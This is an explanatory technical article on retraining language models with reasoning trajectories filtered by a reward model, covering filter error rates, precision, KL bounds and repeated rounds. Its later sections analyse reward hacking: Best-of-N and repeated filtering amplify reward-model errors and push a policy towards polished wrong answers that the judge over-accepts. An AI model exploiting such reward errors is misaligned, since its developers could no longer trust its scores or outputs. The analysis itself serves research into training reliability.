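# Retraining language models offline on reasoning trajectories filtered by a reward model: what the filtering does and does not guarantee

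## How a language model is retrained on filtered reasoning trajectories

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. It generates text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. When the text is an attempt at a task, including the reasoning, any calls to outside tools and the final answer, researchers call it a *trajectory*. They call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour using scores.

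Since about 2022, developers have improved the reasoning of language models by having a model attempt a set of problems many times, scoring the attempts, discarding those that score badly and training the model on the rest. This is cheaper than paying people to write solutions, and it uses the same code as ordinary fine-tuning. The method is called rejection sampling, filtered behaviour cloning or rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), among other names. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert counts it among the most widely used and least documented methods in its field.

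The developer wants trajectories that are good by some standard, called the *true reward*. To select them, the developer uses a *filter*, a rule that decides which trajectories enter the training set. Filters make mistakes. A filter often uses a *reward model*, a second neural network trained to estimate how good a trajectory is.

### One problem, eight attempts

Suppose a developer is retraining a model using this problem: Mara buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, gives away 18 pencils and shares the rest equally among 6 children. How many does each child get? The answer is 7. The developer first samples eight solutions from the *base policy*, which is the model before retraining. A reward model then scores each solution between 0 and 1.

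| | Solution | Answer | Sound? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 18 = 42; 42 ÷ 6 = 7 | 7 | yes | 0.95 |
| 2 | As solution 1, then a check that 6 × 7 + 18 = 60 | 7 | yes | 0.91 |
| 3 | 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 18 = 48; 48 ÷ 6 = 8 | 8 | no | 0.84 |
| 4 | 5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 18 = 42; stops there | 42 | no | 0.58 |
| 5 | 18 pencils are 1.5 boxes, so 3.5 boxes remain; each box gives every child 2 pencils; 3.5 × 2 = 7 | 7 | yes | 0.46 |
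| 6 | 5 × 12 = 60; 60 ÷ 6 = 10 | 10 | no | 0.38 |
| 7 | 12 − 5 = 7 | 7 | no | 0.21 |
| 8 | 5 + 12 + 18 = 35; 35 ÷ 6 is about 6 | 6 | no | 0.07 |

If the developer keeps every solution that scores above 0.7, solutions 1, 2 and 3 go into the training set. Solution 3 is wrong, but it is laid out like a textbook answer and has only one wrong digit. Solution 5 is right but is left out, perhaps because the reward model's training data contained few solutions that count in boxes. The filter has accepted one of the five bad solutions (a *false positive rate* of 20%) and rejected one of the three good ones (a *false negative rate* of 33%). Two of the three accepted solutions are good (a *precision* of 67%), compared with three of the eight solutions before filtering.

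In the last step the developer trains the model on the kept set $\mathcal{D}^+$ by minimising the ordinary next-token loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}^+|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}^+}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ a kept solution, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss falls as the policy gives more probability to each token of the kept solutions.

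The score determines only which solutions are kept and does not appear in this formula, so training gives the "48" in solution 3 the same weight as the "42" in solution 1. The formula also leaves out the rejected solutions, so no term directly lowers the probability of "12 − 5 = 7". That probability falls only insofar as the probabilities of all solutions must sum to one.

### Selection rules and kinds of filter

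One way to choose trajectories is to keep those that score above a threshold. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) defines this filter as $F(x,y;\tau) = \mathbb{1}[R(x,y) > \tau]$, which is 1 when the reward $R$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold need not be high. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses the average score. With a threshold, a problem may contribute all of its solutions to the training set, or none.

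A pass-or-fail rule needs only a yes or no for each solution. If the developer runs a program that checks whether the final answer is 7, solutions 1, 2, 5 and 7 pass. The program keeps the unusual correct solution that the reward model rejected, but it also keeps a solution whose reasoning is nonsense.

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of the N solutions to a problem, here solution 1. (The term also refers to showing users the top-scoring response without retraining the model.) Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, preferred ranking responses within a prompt because it does not depend on the scale of the scores, and because developers usually train reward models by comparing responses to the same prompt. But best-of-N keeps one solution per problem even when all eight are wrong, and it tends to favor solutions that the reward model overrates.

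The choice of rule also changes which problems remain in the training set. Lambert gives a table of scores for five prompts with four responses each. Taking the best response per prompt gives one training example for every prompt, including one whose best response scores only 0.6. Taking the five best responses overall drops that prompt and includes two responses to another.

As for where the scores come from, filters fall into four kinds:

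- An *outcome reward model* estimates whether a solution reaches the right final answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained one on sampled solutions, using as the label whether each solution's final answer matched the reference.
- A *process reward model* scores each step. For theirs, Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first serious mistake in 1,560 solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. A good one would catch solution 3 at its second step. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) uses such a model to guide a search for reasoning traces to train on.
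- A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose model that receives the problem, the solution and some grading instructions in its prompt and writes a verdict.
- A *program check* runs code and learns nothing. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, kept a solution only if its answer was right and its calculations held up when evaluated in Python.

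The program check makes no errors about the final answer, but a solution can pass it with unsound reasoning, as solution 7 shows. Uesato and colleagues asked human annotators to look for mistakes in solutions to grade-school word problems that reached the correct final answer. After training on solutions filtered by final answer, 12.4% of such solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 5.5% after training on the solutions that an outcome reward model ranked highest. Both figures come from models that started from a handful of example solutions, with a reward model also choosing among 96 samples at test time. The figures are noisy. The first ranges from 2.1% if both annotators had to flag an error to 22.8% if one was enough, and the second from 2.6% to 8.4%. Still, they give some reason to think that a learned filter can be stricter about reasoning than an answer check, even though it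 is less reliable about answers.

### Offline, online and in between

Although the last of the four steps is plain imitation, the method can be viewed as reinforcement learning by treating each token as an action and the score as a reward that arrives at the end. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define offline reinforcement learning as using previously collected data and collecting no more during training. Training on a filtered set of trajectories fits that definition, and Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, classify the method as offline reinforcement learning.

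Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the link mathematical, drawing on an older result. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if the filter accepts a trajectory and 0 if not, and let $\pi_0$ be the base policy. Provided the base policy could have produced everything the retrained policy produces, the retrained policy's expected reward $J(\theta)$ is an average over the base policy's trajectories, reweighted by how much more or less likely each has become. Since $z \ge 1 + \log z$ for every positive $z$,

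$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}R(y)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[R(y)\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The expectation on the right is the fine-tuning loss with its sign reversed, up to a positive factor. Minimising the loss therefore raises a lower bound on $J$, the rate at which the filter would accept the new policy's trajectories. This rate equals the true reward only if the filter makes no mistakes. The bound is tight only while the retrained policy stays close to the base policy, and it loosens as the two move apart.

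Online methods sample new solutions throughout training. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the current policy produces a group of solutions to each problem (64 in that work) and a reward model scores them. Each solution's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it in solutions with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap limits how much a single update can gain from changing any token's probability, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model. The updated policy then produces the next solutions. The eight pencil solutions have an average score of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so solution 1 would get an advantage of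 about +1.3 and solution 8 about −1.6. Solution 3, which is wrong, would get +0.9, while solution 5, which is correct, would get −0.3. GRPO would therefore make solution 5 less likely, whereas filtering only leaves it out of the training data.

The two approaches differ in where their trajectories come from and in whether they penalize the policy for bad trajectories. These differences are separate, so some methods fall in between. For example, *DeepSeekMath* includes an "online RFT" that trains only on correct solutions but samples them from the policy as it changes.

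Repeated rounds of filtering also fall between offline and online learning. After one round, the developer can sample a new dataset from the retrained policy, filter it and train again. The data stay fixed within each round, as in offline learning, but each new round uses data from the latest policy, as in online learning. Gulcehre and colleagues call this "growing batch" reinforcement learning. Shorter rounds bring the procedure closer to online learning. In each new round, the filter scores trajectories from a policy it may never have been tested on, so a false positive rate measured in the first round may not hold in the third.

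### Where the method came from

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to imitate recorded actions and dates from work on self-driving vehicles in the late 1980s. Filtered behaviour cloning trains the policy only on the recordings that went well. Reward-weighted regression, a related line of work from the 1990s and 2000s, keeps every recording and weights it by its reward.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea to language-model reasoning. It had a model with 6 billion parameters write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, retrained the original model on it and repeated. Problems that the model never solved gave no training signal, so *STaR* added a second pass that showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on the result as if there had been no hint. The ReST-EM team later tried this second pass in preliminary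 experiments and found that it produced many more solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

Later in 2022, Uesato and colleagues replaced the answer check with a reward model and retrained the language model on the highest-scoring of 96 solutions to each problem. RAFT (April 2023) turned Best-of-N selection by a reward model into a general method, repeated over many short rounds, and tested it on chat responses and images. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) still used RAFT as a baseline for newer algorithms.

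The name RFT comes from Yuan and colleagues (August 2023), who ran a single round. They sampled 100 solutions to each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, applied the program check and removed solutions that repeated the same equations. With a 7-billion-parameter model, about 53 of the 100 solutions were correct but only about 5 of those were distinct, and retraining raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model got 89 of 100 right, but fewer than 3 of those were distinct, and retraining did not improve its accuracy.

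ReST appeared in the same month and is the closest to the procedure described here, because it combined a learned reward model with a threshold that rose over time. Gulcehre and colleagues sampled a large dataset (a "Grow" step), then fine-tuned several times on increasingly selective subsets of it ("Improve" steps), with thresholds from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. On one German-to-English translation benchmark, the average reward-model score rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step with four Improve steps, and to 83.1 after a second Grow step with three more. Human raters preferred every ReST variant to the starting model, but they ranked the variants differently from the reward model's scores and rated one Grow step best. Gulcehre and colleagues suspected that the reward model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data it began with.

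*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, December 2023) introduced ReST-EM. The method again used program checks to filter samples, on competition mathematics and coding problems, and retrained from the original base model in every round to limit drift. "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. In ReST-EM, the first step is sampling with filtering and the second is fine-tuning.

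Of these early works, only that of Uesato and colleagues applies a learned reward model to reasoning, on one set of easy word problems. STaR, RFT and ReST-EM concern reasoning but use program checks, while RAFT and ReST use learned reward models but concern chat, images and translation. Most claims about reasoning trajectories filtered by a reward model therefore involve some extrapolation from one of these two groups.

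### What the evidence has to answer

In the pencil example, a third of the kept data is wrong, and a developer cannot tell which third from the scores alone.

The kept set may not represent what the base policy could do. The filter can remove the only solution that uses a less familiar method, such as counting in boxes. It also removes a problem entirely if every attempt scores below the threshold. The kept solutions can therefore all be correct and still lean towards easy problems and familiar methods.

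The loss trains the policy to imitate the kept trajectories on the problems in the training set. Its behaviour on other problems depends on how the training generalises, and the kept trajectories may contain habits that the filter never scored.

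## Theory: what accepting or rejecting trajectories does to the training data

Basic probability explains much of what filtering does to a dataset, and the results apply to any filter, learned or not. Most of them describe an ideal refit, which real training only approaches, where the developer samples enough trajectories and fits them well enough that the retrained policy exactly reproduces the distribution of the kept data.

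### The distribution of the kept trajectories

Let $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the base policy answers prompt $x$ with trajectory $y$, and let $a(x,y)$ be the probability that the filter accepts that trajectory. For a program check, or a threshold on a reward model's score, $a$ is always 0 or 1. For a language-model judge that samples its verdict, it can lie in between. A trajectory enters the kept set only if the policy produces it and the filter accepts it, so the kept trajectories for $x$ follow the distribution

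$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}[a(x,y)]$$

$Z(x)$ is the acceptance rate, the share of samples for prompt $x$ that pass the filter. If the base policy produces each of the eight pencil solutions with probability 1/8 and the filter accepts only solutions 1, 2 and 3, then $Z=3/8$, and the probability of each accepted solution rises from 1/8 to 1/3 after filtering.

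Because the formula multiplies the base policy's probabilities, a trajectory with zero probability under that policy still has zero probability after filtering. With a pass-or-fail filter, accepted trajectories also keep their relative probabilities, so if the base policy favoured one accepted method over another by three to one, the kept data do too.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, describe $q$ as the closest distribution to the base policy among all those that a pass-or-fail filter would always accept. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when $p$ puts probability where $q$ has little. To see why, take any $p$ that produces only accepted trajectories. Substituting $\pi_0=qZ$ on those trajectories gives

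$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\log\frac{1}{Z}$$

The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first is smallest when $p=q$. So satisfying the filter on a prompt requires a change of at least $\log(1/Z)$. This minimum grows as prompts get harder, from 0.98 for the pencil problem to 4.6 for a problem where only one attempt in a hundred passes.

### When filtering raises the true reward

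Write $r(x,y)$ for the true reward. Its mean is $\mathbb{E}[r]$ before filtering and $\mathbb{E}[ar]/Z$ after, with both expectations over the base policy's samples. Subtracting one from the other,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[ar]-\mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\mathbb{E}[a]}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,r)}{Z}$$

Filtering raises the mean true reward exactly when acceptance and true reward are positively correlated among the policy's own samples. Even a very unreliable filter can meet this condition. But a reward model that ranks other models' solutions well may still give this policy's samples scores that are uncorrelated with their quality.

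The correlation between acceptance and correctness also has to hold within prompts. If a filter accepts every trajectory on easy problems and none on hard ones, acceptance correlates with correctness across the whole dataset. The kept set is then more accurate than the original, but the filter has not improved the answers to any individual problem.

When every trajectory is simply good or bad, the covariance has a compact form. Let $g$ be the share of samples that are good, $t$ the share of good trajectories that the filter accepts (one minus the false negative rate), and $f$ the false positive rate. Then

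$$\mathrm{Cov}(a,r)=g(1-g)(t-f)$$

In the pencil example $g=3/8$, $t=2/3$ and $f=1/5$, so the covariance is 0.109. Dividing by the acceptance rate of 3/8 gives 0.29, which is the rise from 37.5% correct to 66.7%.

The sign of $t-f$, which statisticians call Youden's index, also matters for online training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a noisy pass-or-fail filter and found that the probability of bad responses shrinks when $t-f$ is positive, stays constant when it is zero, and grows until bad responses dominate when it is negative. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with randomly corrupted verdicts, and accuracy fell instead of rising once the noise made $t-f$ negative, as predicted.

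In the model that Rad and colleagues analysed, the policy keeps sampling and the filter keeps scoring, so any positive $t-f$ eventually drives bad responses to zero, and noise only slows the process. A single offline round instead stops at $q$, so the filter's error rates determine where the policy ends up, at least for an ideal refit.

### What fitting the kept trajectories guarantees

Now take a policy $\pi$ that training has moved only part of the way towards $q$. Let $J(\pi)$ be the rate at which the filter accepts its trajectories on a given prompt, and let $u=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed each trajectory's probability. The lower bound that links fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, which follows from $u\ge 1+\log u$, then becomes

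$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;Z+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[a\log u]\;=\;Z\,\big(1+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\big)$$

The middle expression is Qin and Springenberg's bound with its constant written out. At the base policy, where $u=1$ everywhere, both sides equal $Z$ and have the same slope, so the first small step of fine-tuning is a reinforcement-learning step with the filter's accept-or-reject decisions as the reward.

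After that, the bound falls below the true acceptance rate by $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[a(u-1-\log u)]$. This gap is roughly half the squared relative change in probability while the change is small, and it has no upper limit. Suppose the filter is pass-or-fail and training succeeds completely, so that $\pi=q$. The true acceptance rate is then 100%, but the bound guarantees only $Z(1+\log\frac{1}{Z})$, which is 74% for the pencil problem and 20% for a problem where the base policy passes 5% of the time.

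If training brings the policy closer to the kept data than the base policy was, so that $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)<\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)$, the filter is guaranteed to accept the new policy's trajectories more often. But the true reward can fall even as the acceptance rate rises. Suppose the retrained model gives solution 3, the polished wrong one, 70% of the time, and solutions 1 and 2, which are correct, 15% of the time each. Its divergence from the kept data is 0.29, down from 0.98 for the base policy. The filter accepts all of its solutions, but only 30% are correct, down from 37.5% before retraining.

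An ideal refit would not do this, because it would give the three solutions equal weight and reach 67%. The bound, however, is the same whether the policy leans towards the sound solutions or the unsound one. A filter with no false positives partly avoids the problem, because every trajectory it accepts is good and the true success rate is therefore at least the acceptance rate. An exact answer check is such a filter if the developer cares only about final answers.

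Training can change only the $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ term in the last form of the bound. Minimising the fine-tuning loss on one prompt is the same as minimising this term, the *forward* KL divergence. It is large when the policy gives too little probability to some trajectory in the kept data, but it is much less sensitive to probability that the policy places on rejected trajectories.

Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses, of which the filter accepts the first and third. The base policy gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, so the target $q$ is 0.5, 0 and 0.5. A policy with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 produces the rejected response only 10% of the time, compared with 34% for the base policy. It still has a worse forward KL, 0.57 against 0.42, because it gives the third response a probability of only 0.1.

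A retrained model that cannot match $q$ exactly will therefore tend to keep the variety of the accepted solutions but also give some probability to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the *reverse* divergence, with the policy as the first argument and a softened version of the same target as the second, which favours concentrating on a few reliable solutions. In an experiment on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs, Kruszewski and colleagues started from a model that proved 55.3% of theorems at the first attempt and 86.5% within 256 attempts. Training with the forward divergence changed these figures to 61.8% and 88.0%, while GRPO changed them to 70.0% and 81.0%.

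The forward-KL runs sampled online and used an exact filter. Plain RFT minimises the same divergence but reuses a finite pool of samples, which it can overfit, and its policy stays closer to where it started. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) points out that without negative examples the objective holds the policy close to the sampling distribution, which limits how far it can improve before the developer has to sample again. Leaving out negative examples also makes training stable, because an objective that pushes down the probability of bad trajectories from a fixed dataset can fall without limit.

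### Precision falls as problems get harder

Bayes' rule gives the precision of the kept data for a prompt:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{t\,g}{t\,g+f\,(1-g)}$$

If a filter accepts 90% of good trajectories and 10% of bad ones, its precision, the share of accepted trajectories that are good, depends on the prompt. When half the samples are good, precision is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. When 5% are good, it is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 32%, and when 1% are good, it is 8%. The filter is equally accurate in all three cases, but hard prompts produce so many bad trajectories that the 10% it accepts outnumber the good ones.

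Filtering multiplies the ratio of good to bad trajectories by $t/f$, which is 9 here. The kept set is always better than the original, as the covariance identity requires, but it can still be mostly bad. If only 1% of samples are good, a filter that accepts 90% of good trajectories can accept only about one in a thousand bad ones if it is to reach 90% precision.

So precision depends on the ratio of $t$ to $f$, while the difference between them determines only whether filtering helps at all. This distinction matters for measured error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on verifier errors in online training, reports a false positive rate of 2.0% and a false negative rate of 39.2% for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. An LLM judge on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, had rates of 33.6% and 16.2%, respectively. The last three columns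 below apply the formula to these rates.

| Filter | $t-f$ | $t/f$ | Precision, 50% good | Precision, 5% good | Precision, 1% good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.80 | 9 | 90% | 32% | 8% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 30 | 97% | 62% | 23% |
| LLM judge on MATH-500 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 71% | 12% | 2% |

The reward model rejects two in five correct solutions and has a lower Youden's index than the worked example, yet it would produce cleaner training data at every level of difficulty. A strict offline filter is usually better than it looks, provided the developer can sample more solutions. The test may overstate the reward model's accuracy, since its wrong solutions were correct ones that had been artificially corrupted.

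The table also assumes that a filter's error rates are the same on every prompt, but they can vary with difficulty. In one study in the review, a judge without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the filter in the worked example accepted only 51% of good trajectories on the prompts where 5% are good, its precision there would be 21% instead of 32%.

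Drawing more samples makes the problem worse because it brings in prompts that would otherwise have had no accepted trajectory, and good trajectories are rarest on those prompts. Precision on any one prompt does not depend on how many trajectories the developer draws. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed this effect in *Mining or Synthesis?* for iterative Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses and collects new pairs each round.

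They consider a problem where the first accepted trajectory comes on attempt $N$. They assume that the filter accepts every good trajectory and a constant share $\varepsilon$ of bad ones, and that beforehand every value of $g$ is equally likely. They prove that the expected probability that the accepted trajectory is bad rises with $N$. The integral works out to

$$\Pr(\text{bad}\mid\text{first accepted on attempt }N)=\frac{\varepsilon N}{1+\varepsilon N}$$

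With a false positive rate of 10%, the probability that an accepted trajectory is wrong is 17% for a problem that first passes on the second attempt, 50% on the tenth and 86% on the sixty-fourth. This probability approaches 100% as $N$, the number of the first passing attempt, grows. With a very large sampling budget, almost all the trajectories accepted for the last problems to enter the training set are wrong.

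Rao and colleagues then checked the trend on real data. They sampled up to eight solutions per problem from Qwen3-8B, an open model, and kept those whose final answer matched the reference. They grouped the accepted solutions by whether it had taken two, three to four, or five to eight attempts to get both a pass and a failure on the problem. Three mathematicians with doctorates examined 100 solutions from each group, without knowing which group each came from, and judged 28%, 35% and 49% of them to be bad, respectively. The formula gives 24%, 36% and 51% for $\varepsilon=0.16$ and the middle of each range, a closer fit than one would expect from such a crude model.

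These percentages are the share of accepted solutions that are bad (one minus precision), although the paper calls them false-positive rates. A solution with a right answer but unsound reasoning counts as bad, which is why filtering by a simple answer match does so poorly. With two language-model judges, given separate samples, the trend was the same, but the shares were about half and about a quarter of the human figures. This is discouraging for the prospect of cleaning such data with a learned filter.

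Whether the extra mistakes harm the trained model is less clear. When Rao and colleagues raised the budget from 2 to 16 samples, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 21.7% to 20.7% for one model and rose from 56.7% to 57.8% for another. When they held the number of training pairs at 5,000, accuracy hardly changed. They also replaced a fifth of the reference answers with "0". The larger budget then produced a trajectory matching the false answer far more often (28.1% against 4.3%), but it also supplied more to learn from, and after four rounds it still gave the better model (19.1% against 12.7%).

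### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

If a developer draws the same number of samples for every prompt and pools whatever passes, each prompt contributes in proportion to its acceptance rate $Z(x)$. The pooled loss is then, up to a constant, the sum of the per-prompt divergences $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, weighted by $Z(x)$. Weighting the prompts equally requires dividing each prompt's contribution by its acceptance rate. Kruszewski and colleagues include this factor in their derivation but then drop it, which is valid for a single prompt but changes the prompts' relative weights when there are several.

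The pooled loss is the right one for bounding the average acceptance rate, because averaging the lower bound over prompts produces this same weighting. It is poorly suited to improving the model on problems it usually fails. Acceptance rates can also be high on some kinds of problems because the filter is lenient there, and the pooled set then over-represents the problems on which the filter is least useful.

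Take three prompts with 1,000 samples each, and the filter that accepts 90% of good trajectories and 10% of bad ones:

| Good samples | Accepted | Good among accepted | Share of pooled data | Samples needed for 100 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 67% | 200 |
| 5% | 140 | 45 | 19% | 714 |
| 1% | 108 | 9 | 14% | 926 |

With an error-free filter, the shares would be 89%, 9% and 2%. The imperfect filter's shares look more balanced only because false positives add trajectories from the hard prompts.

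The usual remedy is a fixed quota, for example 100 accepted trajectories per prompt. The developer samples each prompt until it fills the quota or reaches a sampling limit. Best-of-N has a built-in quota of one. A variant that needs less compute reuses the existing samples and weights each accepted trajectory by the inverse of the number accepted for its prompt, but this may give a single trajectory a very large weight.

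Equal quotas balance the data across prompts, but they also give more weight to the prompts with the lowest precision. In the example, 67% of the pooled set is good, compared with 43% of a set with equal quotas. A developer with an accurate program check can impose quotas with little downside beyond the extra sampling. A developer with a learned reward model has to choose between data with too few hard problems and data with wrong solutions to them. Quotas can't help with a prompt for which the filter has accepted nothing.

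### Repeated rounds

If a developer repeats the procedure with an ideal refit each time and a filter that does not change, then after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)^k$$

For a pass-or-fail filter, $a$ is 0 or 1, so raising it to a power leaves it unchanged. The first round removes every rejected trajectory, leaving none to remove in later rounds. If the filter is fixed and each refit is ideal, the distribution for a given prompt therefore changes only in the first round.

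Later rounds often help in practice, so the gains must come from something this algebra leaves out. One source is generalisation, where training on some prompts improves the policy on others. Another is prompts that the model solves for the first time. If the base policy passes a problem 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that all 100 samples fail and the problem contributes nothing to the first round. If training on other problems raises the pass rate to 5%, that chance drops to 0.6%. Real refits are also incomplete, so a second round can make some of the improvement that the first one missed.

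The result is different when acceptance is probabilistic. Qin and Springenberg give the example of a policy that is equally likely to choose either of two actions, one that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds. Training on the successes raises the probability of the better action to 2/3. By the formula above, it would reach 4/5 after two rounds and 97% after five. More rounds keep helping here because success is what the developer wants.

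Repeated filtering also overcomes errors that are independent from round to round. Suppose the filter accepts 90% of good trajectories and 10% of bad ones, with an independent draw each time, and only 1% of the base policy's samples are good. The odds of a good sample improve ninefold per round, so the good share rises from 1% to 8%, then 45%, then 88%. Rad and colleagues have a similar finding that noise affects the rate of learning but not its outcome. But a reward model with a fixed threshold always makes the same decision on the same text. With the same error rates, the good share would rise to 8% in the first round and stay there.

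Gupta and Joshi call a judge's errors systematic if they depend on some property of the response, and random if they do not. A judge that samples its verdict may make both kinds of error, accepting some kinds of bad trajectory more often than good ones. Repeated filtering and retraining then concentrates the policy on whatever the filter accepts most often. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of sound solutions, 95% of wrong solutions with a certain polished style, and 10% of other wrong ones. Repetition would then concentrate the policy on the polished wrong solutions, even if the base policy produced them only 5% of the time, compared with 60% for sound solutions and 35% for other wrong ones.

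| Rounds completed | Sound | Polished but wrong | Other wrong | Acceptance rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 35% | 56% | 21% |
| 1 | 85% | 8% | 6% | 77% | 59% |
| 2 | 89% | 10% | 1% | 81% | 89% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 82% | 95% |
| 10 | 68% | 32% | 0% | 85% | 95% |
| 15 | 48% | 52% | 0% | 88% | 95% |

The acceptance rate rises in every round, while the share of sound solutions peaks after the second and then declines. The judge doesn't change, but its false positive rate rises because the remaining wrong solutions are increasingly ones it tends to accept. After two rounds, it accepts wrong solutions at a higher rate than sound ones, which it accepts 80% of the time. The covariance then turns negative, and each further round lowers the share of sound solutions.

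A real filter's false positive rate can change this much. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% as the model producing them got stronger, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. That comparison was between different models, not rounds of filtering. The closest case from repeated filtering is still the translation experiment of Gulcehre and colleagues, in which the reward model scored outputs higher after a second Grow step but human raters did not.

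## Theory: why picking the highest-scoring trajectories magnifies the reward model's errors

A reward model's errors vary in size, so a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring trajectory for each prompt tends to pick one that the model has overrated, usually by more than average.

Suppose the true reward of the base policy's trajectories follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is the true reward plus independent noise with the same distribution. The scores then have variance 2. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 16 trajectories averages about 1.77 × √2 = 2.5. The true reward of the trajectory with that score averages only 1.25, so half of the apparent gain is error, because reward and noise have the same spread and contribute equally to a high score. Selecting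 by true reward would give an average of 1.77.

This reward model's errors average zero across all trajectories, but they are positive on average among the trajectories picked for scoring highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Selecting by a threshold produces the same bias, since trajectories in the top sixteenth of scores average 2.8 in score but 1.4 in true reward.

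### Heavy-tailed errors

When the reward model's error is normally distributed, drawing more candidates always helps. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6 and has a true reward of 2.3, which is still half its score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a more general result. If the error is independent of the true reward and has light enough tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, selecting for ever higher scores produces arbitrarily high true reward.

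Heavy-tailed errors can remove the gain. A Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like a normal one, but extreme values are common enough to make its variance infinite. If the noise is Cauchy instead of normal, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error, because true rewards of that size are far rarer. The highest-scoring trajectory is then little better than one picked at random.

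| Candidates | True reward of the winner, normal noise | True reward of the winner, Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.006 |

The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) covers rewards with intermediate tails, where the chance of exceeding $t$ falls roughly like $\exp(-t^\theta)$ for some positive $\theta$. The reward that Best-of-N obtains can then grow no faster than a power of $\log N$, which rules out the most severe failures. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty lacks this protection, because a policy can greatly raise its average score by giving a tiny probability to responses with enormous errors, while barely increasing the KL divergence.

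### Coverage and the limit on any selection rule

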